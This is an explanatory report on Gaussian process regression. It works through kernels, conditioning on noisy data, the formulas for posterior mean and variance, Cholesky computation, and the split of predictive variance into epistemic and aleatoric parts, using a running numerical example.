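# Gaussian process regression and the calibration of its uncertainty

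## What does a Gaussian process assume about an unknown function?

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements. It predicts the function's value at any input, measured or not, and gives each prediction a variance, from which an error bar can be calculated. Geologists use the method to estimate ore grades between boreholes, and engineers use it as a quick substitute for slow computer simulations. In the chapter *Regression* of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) use it to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from the positions, velocities and accelerations of all seven joints.

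Measurements alone do not determine a function's values elsewhere. Suppose someone measures a function and gets 0.5 at input 0 and 1.0 at input 1. Most people would guess that its value at input 0.5 is near 0.75 but would hesitate to guess its value at input 4. Both reactions assume that nearby inputs have similar function values and that the similarity fades with distance. Gaussian process regression expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over functions, called the prior, which is chosen before the data come in. The data then narrow this distribution, and the result is called the posterior.

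### From a bell curve to a distribution over functions

The mean of a random quantity is its average value. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The mean and variance fully specify a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

Two random quantities also have a covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A multivariate Gaussian extends the bell curve to a list of quantities. A list of means and a table of covariances describe it completely, and any weighted sum of the quantities is also Gaussian.

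A **Gaussian process** is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's value $f(x)$ at each input $x$ as a random variable and assumes that the values at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. We specify it with a prior mean for every input and a **kernel** $k(x, x')$, which is the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$.

The definition is usable because it only concerns "any finite set" of inputs. A function on the real line has infinitely many values, but the joint distribution of $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ is the same whether we write it down alone or as part of a longer list that includes $f(0.5)$ and $f(4)$. Two measurements and one test input therefore need only a three-by-three table of covariances, and we can ignore the rest of the function. Garnett, in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes*, cites Kolmogorov's extension theorem,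 which shows that finite descriptions that agree with one another in this way define a single random function.

Practitioners usually set the prior mean to zero everywhere. Neal (1998), in *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, explains that this expresses a lack of knowledge about the function's overall level, not a belief that the level is zero. However, a zero-mean prior with variance 1 puts 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96 at each input, so it would be a bad prior for measurements around 500. Subtracting a typical value from the data first removes most of this problem.

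Straight-line regression is a special case of Gaussian process regression. Let $f(x) = a + bx$, with independent Gaussian priors of mean 0 and variance 1 on $a$ and $b$. The function values are then jointly Gaussian with kernel $k(x, x') = 1 + xx'$. Every function drawn from this prior is a straight line, so exact measurements at two different inputs would determine it everywhere. Most of the interest in Gaussian processes comes from kernels that restrict the function much less.

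### The kernel as a statement about similarity

The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x, x') = s_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s_f^2$ is the **signal variance**, the prior variance of the function at a single input, and $\ell$ is the **length-scale**, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before their function values become nearly uncorrelated. When both equal 1, as in the running example, the correlation between two function values is 0.88 at distance 0.5, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.0003 at distance 4.

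The difference between two function values has variance $2s_f^2(1 - \text{correlation})$, so the standard deviation of the change is about 0.48 between inputs half a unit apart and about 0.89 between inputs one unit apart. At distance 4 it is 1.41, the same as for two unrelated quantities of variance 1. The function's value at input 4 is uncertain because the nearest measurement is at input 1, three units away, where the correlation is only 0.01.

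Raising the signal variance from 1 to 4 doubles the vertical scale of every function but does not change the correlations. Raising the length-scale from 1 to 2 stretches the functions horizontally and raises the correlation at distance 1 from 0.61 to 0.88. Rasmussen and Williams relate the length-scale to how often a function drawn from this prior crosses zero from below, which is on average $1/(2\pi\ell)$ times per unit of input, or about once every 6.3 length-scales.

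Conventions for this kernel vary between textbooks and software. In the chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, Gramacy starts from a kernel without the factor of one half in the exponent, so the correlation at distance 1 is 37%, compared with 61% under the formula above. The same chapter describes a way to see what a kernel implies, which is to compute the covariance of every pair among 100 inputs spread between 0 and 10, draw 100 numbers at random from the resulting multivariate Gaussian, and connect the points. Each run produces a different smooth curve with several bumps, mostly between −2 and 2.

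A valid kernel must give every weighted sum of function values a variance of zero or more, a property called positive semidefiniteness. Not every formula that falls with distance has this property. For example, if $f(A)$, $f(B)$ and $f(C)$ each had variance 1, and $f(B)$ had correlation 0.9 with both $f(A)$ and $f(C)$, but $f(A)$ and $f(C)$ had correlation 0, then the variance of $f(A) - f(B) + f(C)$ would be $3 - 3.6 = -0.6$, which is impossible.

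### Smoothness, and what the prior rules out

The squared exponential kernel carries a further assumption that is easy to miss, because neither of its settings controls it. Functions drawn from it have derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams report the objection of the statistician Michael Stein, who considers such strong smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. That family has an extra parameter $\nu$ for smoothness. Writing $r$ for the distance between two inputs, the correlation for $\nu = 1/2$ is $\exp(-r/\ell)$, and for $\nu = 3/2$ it is

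$$\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)$$

A Matérn function has a first derivative only if $\nu$ is greater than 1, a second derivative only if $\nu$ is greater than 2, and so on. The table gives the correlations for length-scale 1.

| Kernel | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 4 | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.0003 | all orders |
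| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.005 | two |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.008 | one |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.018 | none |

The last row is rough because of its behaviour at very short distances. Under the squared exponential kernel, a step of 0.01 typically changes the function by about 0.01, and a step of 0.0001 changes it by about 0.0001, so the typical slope stays near 1. Under the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, the same steps typically change the function by about 0.14 and 0.014, giving slopes of about 14 and 141. The slope keeps growing as the step shrinks, so the function has no derivative.

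According to *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025), the Matérn family ranges from independent values at every input when $\nu = 0$, where a measurement would carry no information about its neighbours, to the squared exponential kernel as $\nu$ goes to infinity. Data often cannot determine which $\nu$ to use. Rasmussen and Williams think it is very hard to tell $\nu = 7/2$ from anything smoother with a finite, noisy sample, and they consider 3/2 and 5/2 probably the most interesting values for machine learning. Matérn and squared exponential kernels both remain widely used, and the review *The Matérn Model* (2023) calls the Matérn model central to the machine-learning literature on Gaussian processes.

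Some beliefs about a function can't be represented by any Gaussian process. Neal gives the example of a function with a jump at an unknown location. Across any short gap, the change in such a function is almost always tiny but very occasionally large, and a Gaussian distribution does not have that shape. Another of his examples is a function whose smoothness or scale of variation differs between regions in an unknown way. The usual remedy is to let the kernel's settings vary across the inputs and give them their own prior, which makes the combined prior non-Gaussian.

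### Measurements, and two different things to predict

Measurements rarely return the function value itself. The standard observation model is

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance $s_n^2$ at every input, and is independent from one measurement to the next. The running example uses a **noise variance** of 0.1, so a typical measurement error is about 0.32. The length-scale, the signal variance and the noise variance together are the hyperparameters of the model.

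Two measurements at the same input share one function value but have independent errors, so their difference has variance 0.2. Measurements at inputs 0 and 1 have covariance 0.61, the same as the function values, because independent errors add nothing to it. The errors do raise the variance of each measurement to 1.1, which lowers the measurements' correlation to 0.55. Some applications, such as deterministic computer simulations, need no noise term because the same input always gives the same output.

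A prediction at a new input can then be of either $f(x)$, the underlying value, or $y$, the number that the next measurement would return. The best guess is the same for both, but the variance for $y$ is larger by the noise variance. Before any data arrive, the 95% range in the running example is ±1.96 for the function value and ±2.06 for a new measurement. This small difference matters more as data accumulate, because uncertainty about the function can shrink towards zero while the range for a new measurement never falls below ±0.62.

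Whether the function value or a new noisy observation is the relevant target depends on the use. A geologist may want the true ore grade at a spot, whereas someone checking a model against new readings can only compare it with noisy measurements. The chapter *Regression* uses "predictive variance" for both the variance of the function value and that variance plus the noise variance. In this report, it always means the variance of a new noisy observation.

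An **interval** is a range of values with a stated probability of containing the target, such as the prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations for 95%. **Coverage** is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The tutorial *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* describes its shaded band as having a 95% probability of containing the true function value at any input. That probability follows from the prior and the noise model, and whether it matches the observed frequency depends on how well they describe the real process.

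### Where the method came from

The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. *Regression* describes related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele in 1880, and by Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener, who worked out in the 1940s how to predict a time series from its past. Geostatisticians used the same kind of prediction for maps. Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, estimated gold grades from scattered samples, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron built a general theory on that work and named it kriging. Its users mostly kept to two or three input dimensions, which are enough to describe a map or an ore body.

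Anthony O'Hagan extended the method to general regression in 1978. He placed a Bayesian prior on the unknown curve itself, derived the prediction equations still in use, and applied them to several problems with one input. In 1989 Jerome Sacks and colleagues used the method to approximate computer simulations, including one of a circuit in which six transistor widths determined the clock error.

Machine learning researchers came to Gaussian processes through neural networks. Radford Neal studied Bayesian neural networks, in which every weight has a prior distribution, and showed that for a large class of them the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Williams and Rasmussen (1995) built on this result in *Gaussian Processes for Regression* by replacing the network with a Gaussian process. They argued that a simple prior over weights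 implies a complicated prior over functions, whereas with a Gaussian process one can state the prior over functions directly and, for fixed hyperparameters, compute predictions exactly with matrix operations.

Williams and Rasmussen's early results were encouraging but not decisive. On a simulated robot-arm problem with 200 training examples, they reported a test error of 1.126, compared with 1.146 for David MacKay's Bayesian network and 1.094 for Neal's. The theoretical minimum was 1.0. Neal's convergence result had not specified which kernel an infinite network corresponds to, but Williams soon derived it for certain kinds of network.

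By 1998 Neal was puzzled that such a simple idea had attracted so few Bayesian statisticians. He suspected that they were confusing the properties of the unknown function with those of the best prediction of it. The two can look quite different because a prediction from noisy data averages over many candidate functions, and the average is usually smoother than any of them.

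## How does conditioning on noisy data give a posterior mean and variance?

With Gaussian noise, exact formulas give this average over candidate functions and how widely the candidates spread around it. A slow but simple way to approximate both is to draw functions from the prior of the running example, add simulated noise to each function's values at inputs 0 and 1, and keep only the functions whose simulated measurements are close to the real ones, 0.5 and 1.0. The remaining functions are approximate draws from the posterior. Their values at input 0.5 average about 0.776, with a variance of about 0.087.

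*Regression* describes the noise-free version of this procedure and notes that it would be inefficient. If "close" means within 0.01, only about one function in 23,000 is kept in the running example, and each further measurement greatly reduces that fraction. Conditioning a multivariate Gaussian gives the same answer with a few matrix operations.

### The joint distribution of the data and the unknown value

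Suppose we have $n$ measurements $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and want the function value $f(x_*)$ at a test input $x_*$. The covariance between measurements $i$ and $j$ is $k(x_i, x_j)$, plus the noise variance $s_n^2$ if $i$ and $j$ are the same measurement. The covariance matrix of the measurements is therefore $K + s_n^2 I$, where $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values and $I$ is the identity matrix.

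The covariance between $y_i$ and $f(x_*)$ is $k(x_i, x_*)$, with no noise term, because the measurement error is independent of the function. Let $k_*$ be the column of these $n$ covariances. With a prior mean of zero, the joint distribution is

$$\begin{pmatrix} y \\ f(x_*) \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \begin{pmatrix} K + s_n^2 I & k_* \\ k_*^T & k(x_*, x_*) \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

where the superscript $T$ turns a column into a row. For the test input 0.5 in the running example, the covariance matrix is

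$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.607 & 0.882 \\ 0.607 & 1.1 & 0.882 \\ 0.882 & 0.882 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The noise variance appears only in the first two diagonal entries. The lecture notes *Gaussian Process Regression*, which share their title with Gramacy's chapter, warn against adding it to the covariances that involve the test input. This mistake is easy to make in code when a test input is the same as a training input.

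### Splitting the unknown value into two independent parts

Textbooks usually derive the conditional distribution by dividing one Gaussian density by another and rearranging the result. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) sets out in full a shorter proof, which splits $f(x_*)$ into a part that we can calculate from the data and a remainder that is independent of the data.

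Consider predicting $f(x_*)$ by a weighted sum of the measurements, $w^T y$. Its expected squared error is

$$E\left[(f(x_*) - w^T y)^2\right] = k(x_*, x_*) - 2 w^T k_* + w^T (K + s_n^2 I) w$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $(K + s_n^2 I) w = k_*$, so the best weights are $w = (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$. Let $r = f(x_*) - w^T y$ be the error that remains with these weights. Its covariance with the measurements is

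$$\text{Cov}(y, r) = k_* - (K + s_n^2 I) w = 0$$

The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with every measurement, but uncorrelated variables are not always independent. The blog post *Derivation of conditional distribution for Jointly Gaussian random vectors* gives the example of $X$ uniform between −1 and 1 and $Y = X^2$. Their covariance is zero because the contributions from positive and negative $X$ cancel, even though $X$ determines $Y$.

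For jointly Gaussian quantities, unlike random variables in general, zero correlation implies independence. The lecture notes *The Multivariate Normal Distribution* (2021) prove this for two variables using the moment generating function, which determines their joint distribution and splits into one factor per variable when the correlation is zero. The remainder $r$ is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities, so it is jointly Gaussian with the measurements. Since it is also uncorrelated with them, it is independent of them.

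We can now write $f(x_*) = w^T y + r$. Once the measurements are known, the first term is a fixed number, while $r$ has the same distribution as before: Gaussian with mean zero. The posterior of $f(x_*)$ is therefore Gaussian, with mean $w^T y$ and the variance of $r$. Because $r$ is uncorrelated with $y$, its variance equals its covariance with $f(x_*)$, which is $k(x_*, x_*) - w^T k_*$. Substituting the weights gives the two central formulas of Gaussian process regression:

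$$m(x_*) = k_*^T (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^T (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Without the Gaussian assumption, the weights would still give the best linear prediction, and $v(x_*)$ would still be its average squared error over all possible datasets. However, the remainder could be larger for some observed values than for others, so $v(x_*)$ might be wrong for the dataset we have.

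*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) also uses a geometric interpretation of this result throughout. In this interpretation, each zero-mean random quantity is a vector whose length is its standard deviation, with uncorrelated quantities at right angles. The posterior mean is the perpendicular projection of $f(x_*)$ onto the space spanned by the measurements, and the posterior standard deviation is the distance from $f(x_*)$ to that space.

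### The mean as a weighted sum

At input 0.5, both measurements get a weight of 0.517, so the posterior mean is $0.517 \times 0.5 + 0.517 \times 1.0 = 0.776$. This is slightly more than the plain average of 0.75 because the weights add up to 1.03. The weights don't have to sum to 1 or be positive. At input 4 they are −0.008 and 0.014, and the mean is about 0.01.

Grouping the same formula differently gives the whole curve at once. Let $\alpha = (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} y$, which does not depend on the test input. The posterior mean is then a sum of kernels, one centred on each training input:

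$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

In the running example, $m(x) = -0.067\, k(x, 0) + 0.946\, k(x, 1)$, which is a large bump centred on input 1 minus a very small one centred on input 0. The small coefficient is negative because the large bump contributes 0.574 at input 0, more than the measured value of 0.5.

The curve equals 0.507 at input 0 and 0.905 at input 1, so it does not pass through the data. We can see how the noise causes this by splitting the two measurements into their average, 0.75, and half their difference, 0.25. The formula multiplies the average by 0.94 and the half-difference by 0.80. It shrinks the half-difference more because neighbouring function values usually resemble each other under this prior, so a difference between two measurements is more likely than their average to come from noise. *Regression* shows that the same happens with any number of measurements.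 The formula separates the data into patterns and multiplies each by $\lambda / (\lambda + s_n^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of that pattern under the prior. For most kernels in use, rapidly varying patterns have small $\lambda$ and nearly disappear, so the prediction is usually smoother than the function, as Neal said.

The same curve comes out of a method that has no probability distribution over functions. **Kernel ridge regression** looks for the function $g$ that minimises

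$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g(x_i) - y_i)^2 + \lambda \|g\|^2$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is a constant that the user chooses, and the norm $\|g\|$ measures the size and roughness of $g$ in a way that depends on the kernel. If $g$ is a sum of kernels with coefficients $\alpha$, its squared norm is $\alpha^T K \alpha$. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the minimiser is $k_*^T (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} y$, which is the posterior mean if $\lambda = s_n^2 / n$.

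In the running example, $\lambda$ is 0.05. The lowest-norm curve that passes through both data points has no data error but a penalty of 0.051. The posterior mean has a mean squared error of 0.004 and a penalty of 0.041, for a lower total of 0.046. Someone who only wants a curve can therefore use either method. Interpreting $v(x)$ as the variance of a probability distribution around that curve requires the Gaussian assumptions.

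### The variance and the distance to the data

The formula for $v(x_*)$ takes the prior variance and subtracts the part that the measurements account for. If there is only one measurement, and its prior correlation with $f(x_*)$ is $\rho$, then according to *Gaussian Processes* it multiplies the standard deviation of $f(x_*)$ by $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. A weakly correlated measurement therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 13% of the standard deviation, while a correlation of 0.9 removes 56%.

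At input 0.5, the measurement at input 0 alone would reduce the variance by 0.708, from 1 to 0.292, and so would the measurement at input 1. Together they reduce it by 0.913, less than the sum of the two reductions, because the measurements are correlated and provide some of the same information. That leaves $v(0.5) = 0.087$. The table gives the posterior at six inputs, with 95% ranges for the function value.

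| Input | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.507 | 0.087 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.087 | 0.20 to 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.087 | 0.33 to 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 0.614 | −0.97 to 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.978 | −1.81 to 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.9998 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

The posterior variance at input 0.5 is almost the same as at the two measured inputs, 0 and 1. Measurement errors limit how well the data determine the function at 0 and 1, while the estimate at 0.5 averages two equally relevant measurements.

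As the test input moves beyond 1, the mean falls back to the prior mean of zero and the variance rises to the signal variance of 1. This happens because the mean and the reduction in variance are both calculated from $k_*$, whose entries approach zero as the test input moves away from the data. The reduction in variance contains $k_*$ twice, so it shrinks faster than the mean. At input 3, the mean is still 0.127, but the variance is 98% of its prior value.

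The prediction at input 4 is therefore almost entirely the choice of whoever set the prior. If the prior mean is a function $\mu(x)$ instead of zero, we apply the same formula to the differences between the data and $\mu$ and then add $\mu$ back:

$$m(x_*) = \mu(x_*) + k_*^T (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} (y - \mu(X))$$

Here $\mu(X)$ is the list of prior means at the training inputs. A constant prior mean of 0.75 would change the prediction at input 0.5 only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.75, but would change the prediction at input 4 from 0.01 to 0.76. The variances would stay the same.

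### Why the observed values do not affect the variance

The vector $y$ appears in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. For fixed hyperparameters, the measurements affect $v(x_*)$ only through their locations and noise levels. This is because $v(x_*)$ is the variance of the remainder $r$, which is independent of the measurements.

Suppose the measurements at inputs 0 and 1 had been 5 and −5. Under the prior, the difference between these two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.99, so a difference of 10 would be strong evidence that the prior or the noise variance is wrong. The posterior mean at input 0.5 would be 0, and the posterior variance would still be 0.087.

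Because of this property, someone who has measured at input 0 can calculate that a measurement at input 1 will reduce the variance at input 0.5 from 0.292 to 0.087. They can compare this reduction with what other inputs would give before taking a second reading. *Regression* notes that Sacks and colleagues discussed this kind of experimental design for computer simulations.

With fixed hyperparameters, the posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, which is a serious weakness of the error bars. Kanagawa and colleagues attribute this independence to the assumption that the model is well specified, which they say is usually false in practice, and warn that it can lead to miscalibrated uncertainty. The common remedy is to choose the hyperparameters from the data, for example by maximising the marginal likelihood. The observed values then affect the variance, but only through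 a few settings that usually apply to all inputs, so a surprising measurement at one input does not widen the error bars specifically around that input.

### Computing the answer

Programs usually avoid calculating the inverse of $K + s_n^2 I$. The algorithm in *Regression* uses a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as $L L^T$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. This is faster and numerically more stable than inversion. A system of equations with matrix $L$ is easy to solve because the first equation has one unknown and each later equation adds one more. The table shows each step for the test input 0.5.

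| Step | Calculation | Running example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factorise $K + s_n^2 I = L L^T$ | $L$ has rows (1.049, 0) and (0.578, 0.875) | $n^3/6$ |
| 2 | Solve $L b = y$, then $L^T \alpha = b$ | $b$ = (0.477, 0.828), $\alpha$ = (−0.067, 0.946) | $n^2/2$ per system |
| 3 | $m(x_*) = k_*^T \alpha$ | 0.776 | $n$ |
| 4 | Solve $L u = k_*$ | $u$ = (0.841, 0.452) | $n^2/2$ |
| 5 | $v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - u^T u$ | 1 − 0.708 − 0.205 = 0.087 | $n$ |

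The factorisation takes the measurements in order. Each entry of $b$ is the difference between a measurement and its prediction from the earlier ones, in standard deviations of that prediction. After the first measurement, the model predicts 0.276 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.875. The actual value of 1.0 is 0.828 standard deviations higher, which is the second entry of $b$. Each squared entry of $u$ is the variance that the corresponding measurement removes. The first removes 0.708 and the second removes a further 0.205.

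Each new measurement subtracts another squared term from the posterior variance and leaves the earlier terms unchanged, so the variance never increases as data arrive if the hyperparameters are fixed. *Regression* includes this result as an exercise and notes that it does not hold in general for other priors and noise models.

Steps 1 and 2 run once per dataset, and steps 3 to 5 run once per test input. The factorisation takes up most of the computation when $n$ is large, because doubling the number of measurements multiplies its operations by eight. It takes about 170 million operations for 1,000 measurements and about 15 trillion for the 44,484 training cases in the robot-arm problem. Storing the matrix for that problem in double precision would take about 16 gigabytes. Rasmussen and Williams instead used an approximation with a subset of 4,096 cases. Whether the error bars remain reliable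 under such approximations is a separate question.

### Exact measurements

If the noise variance shrinks to zero and $K$ is invertible, the posterior mean becomes $k_*^T K^{-1} y$, which passes through every data point. At a training input $x_i$, $k_*^T$ is row $i$ of $K$, so $k_*^T K^{-1}$ is row $i$ of the identity matrix and the mean is $y_i$. The posterior variance is zero at the training inputs, but some uncertainty remains between them. In the running example without noise, the mean at input 0.5 is 0.824 and the variance is 0.030.

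The posterior mean of 0.824 is well above 0.75, the value on a straight line between the two points, because the prior mean is zero. A smooth function that is positive at both inputs and returns towards zero beyond them tends to bulge upwards in between.

In the noise-free case, the posterior standard deviation at an input also has a meaning that does not involve probability. Kanagawa and colleagues show that it is the largest error the interpolating curve can make there for any function whose norm is at most 1. At input 0.5, this error is 0.17. The largest possible error grows in proportion to the norm, so it would be 0.87 for functions with a norm of up to 5. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a good upper limit on the function's norm is known.

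Exact interpolation can be numerically unstable. Suppose two noise-free measurements at inputs 0 and 0.01 give 0.50 and 0.51. The two rows of $K$ are nearly identical, so the coefficients $\alpha$ are about −100 and 100, and their contributions to the prediction almost cancel. If the second measurement were 0.52, both coefficients would roughly double. With a noise variance of 0.1, the coefficients for the original pair are only 0.19 and 0.29. *Gaussian Process Regression* gives numerical stability as a second reason to include a noise term.

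### The same result from regression on features

The formulas can also be reached through ordinary Bayesian linear regression. Let $f(x) = \phi(x)^T w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features of the input, such as 1, $x$ and $x^2$, and $w$ is now a list of unknown coefficients. Give $w$ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_p$, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the features of the training inputs. Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior for $w$ with

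$$\text{mean } \frac{1}{s_n^2} A^{-1} \Phi y, \qquad \text{covariance } A^{-1}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{s_n^2} \Phi \Phi^T + \Sigma_p^{-1}$$

Multiplying by $\phi(x_*)$ gives a mean and variance for $f(x_*)$. *Regression* shows by matrix algebra that they equal $m(x_*)$ and $v(x_*)$ for the kernel $k(x, x') = \phi(x)^T \Sigma_p\, \phi(x')$. The kernel version uses an $n \times n$ matrix however many features there are, so it still works for the squared exponential kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features.

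For the straight-line prior described earlier, with kernel $1 + xx'$, the two measurements give a posterior mean of 0.496 for the intercept and 0.458 for the slope. Both routes predict 0.725 at input 0.5, with a variance of 0.048. At input 4 they predict 2.33 with a variance of 2.04, so the 95% range runs from −0.47 to 5.13. With the same data and noise, the squared exponential kernel gave a range of −1.95 to 1.97. The two models nearly agree between the measurements but disagree strongly outside them, where the straight line continues its trend and the squared exponential model's mean returns to zero. Neither variance accounts for uncertainty about which kernel is right.

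### Predictions at several inputs at once

The split into a predictable part and a remainder works for any number of test inputs together. The remainders at two test inputs $x$ and $x'$ are jointly Gaussian and independent of the data, and their covariance is

$$c(x, x') = k(x, x') - k(x)^T (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} k(x')$$

where $k(x)$ is the column of covariances between $f(x)$ and the function values at the training inputs. The posterior is therefore itself a Gaussian process, with mean function $m$ and kernel $c$. The posterior variance is the special case $v(x) = c(x, x)$. This posterior can serve as the prior for the next batch of data, and updating in batches gives the same result as using all the data at once.

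Posterior correlations can be quite different from prior correlations. For example, the function values at inputs −0.5 and 0.5, on either side of the measurement at input 0, have a correlation of 0.61 under the prior and −0.12 under the posterior. *Regression* explains the change of sign for exact measurements, where a smooth function must pass through the measured point. If the function lies below the posterior mean on one side of that point, it tends to lie above the mean on the other.

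We need these covariances to compute the uncertainty of any quantity that combines several function values, such as the average of $f(4)$ and $f(4.5)$ in the running example. Each value has a variance of almost exactly 1, and their posterior correlation is 0.88. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the average has variance 0.94 and a 95% range of ±1.90 around its mean. Treating the two errors as independent would give ±1.39, which is much too narrow. For the difference $f(4.5) - f(4)$, assuming independence would make the range too wide, at ±2.77 instead of the correct ±0.95.

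Sums, averages and differences of function values are all weighted sums, so the posterior mean and covariances give their distributions exactly. There is usually no exact formula for the function's highest value over a region, or for the probability that the function stays below a limit throughout the region. Wilson and colleagues recommend estimating such quantities by drawing many functions from the posterior. The usual way is to calculate the posterior covariance matrix for all the test inputs and factorise it, which takes computing time that grows with the cube of the number of test inputs.

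Their alternative is to draw from the prior first and correct the draw afterwards, a method that geostatisticians already used in the 1970s. The computer draws a function $\tilde{f}$ from the prior, together with simulated noisy measurements $\tilde{y}$ of it at the training inputs, and then calculates

$$\tilde{f}(x) + k(x)^T (K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} (y - \tilde{y})$$

Suppose a prior draw has the value 0.3 at input 0.5 and simulated measurements of −0.2 and 0.6. The real measurements are higher by 0.7 and 0.4, so the corrected value is $0.3 + 0.517 \times (0.7 + 0.4) = 0.87$. The corrected draw has exactly the posterior distribution, because the correction replaces the part of $\tilde{f}$ that depends on the simulated data and keeps the rest, which is independent of that data. Drawing exactly from the prior at many inputs also takes a lot of computation, so Wilson and colleagues approximate the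 prior draw, which makes the computation proportional to the number of test inputs.

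## What do the two parts of the predictive variance measure?

A new measurement is harder to predict than the function value because it includes a fresh measurement error. If we call the new measurement $y_* = f(x_*) + \varepsilon_*$ and predict it with the posterior mean, the error is

$$y_* - m(x_*) = \left(f(x_*) - m(x_*)\right) + \varepsilon_*$$

The average square of the bracket is $v(x_*)$, and the average square of $\varepsilon_*$ is $s_n^2$. Their product averages to zero, because the new measurement error is independent of the function and of the earlier data. Therefore

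$$\text{Var}(y_* \mid \text{data}) = v(x_*) + s_n^2$$

This is a case of the **law of total variance**, which holds for any random quantities with finite variance:

$$\text{Var}(y_* \mid \text{data}) = E\left[\text{Var}(y_* \mid f(x_*))\right] + \text{Var}\left(E[y_* \mid f(x_*)]\right)$$

The outer average and variance are over the posterior distribution of $f(x_*)$. If we knew the function value, a new measurement would still have variance $s_n^2$, so the first term is $s_n^2$. The expected measurement for a given function value is the function value itself, so the second term is its posterior variance, $v(x_*)$.

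| Input | Posterior variance | Noise variance | Predictive variance | 95% range for the function | 95% range for a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.1 | 0.187 | 0.20 to 1.35 | −0.07 to 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.1 | 1.0998 | −1.95 to 1.97 | −2.05 to 2.07 |

Noise makes up 53% of the predictive variance at input 0.5 and only 9% at input 4. The variances add, but the interval widths do not. At input 0.5, the interval is ±0.58 for the function and ±0.62 for the noise alone, but the interval for a new measurement is ±0.85, which is narrower than their sum of ±1.20.

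### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Many researchers call $v(x_*)$ the **epistemic** part of the variance and $s_n^2$ the **aleatoric** part. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the measurements, which remains even with more data at the same input.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". A reader who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of its meaning as of the result of a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle the question. For Gaussian processes, they assign the noise variance to the aleatoric part and write that the rest of the predictive variance "could be considered as epistemic uncertainty".

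Separating the two parts of the variance is useful for deciding where to collect data. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian process to 50 noisy measurements of a function with two inputs. Their map of the total variance had high and low regions, but an engineer would need separate maps of the two parts to see whether further measurements would help in the high ones.

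Repeated measurement at a single input shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the function value there has prior variance 1, and we measure it $n$ times with noise variance 0.1. The average of the measurements carries all their information about the function value, and its error has variance $s_n^2/n$. We can therefore treat it as one measurement with less noise:

$$v_n = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + s_n^2/n} = \frac{s_n^2}{n + s_n^2}$$

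| Measurements | Posterior variance | Predictive variance | 95% range for the function | 95% range for a new measurement | New measurements inside the function's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | ±1.96 | ±2.06 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.191 | ±0.59 | ±0.86 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.110 | ±0.20 | ±0.65 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.101 | ±0.06 | ±0.62 | 15% |

The posterior variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, while the variance of a new measurement levels off at 0.1.

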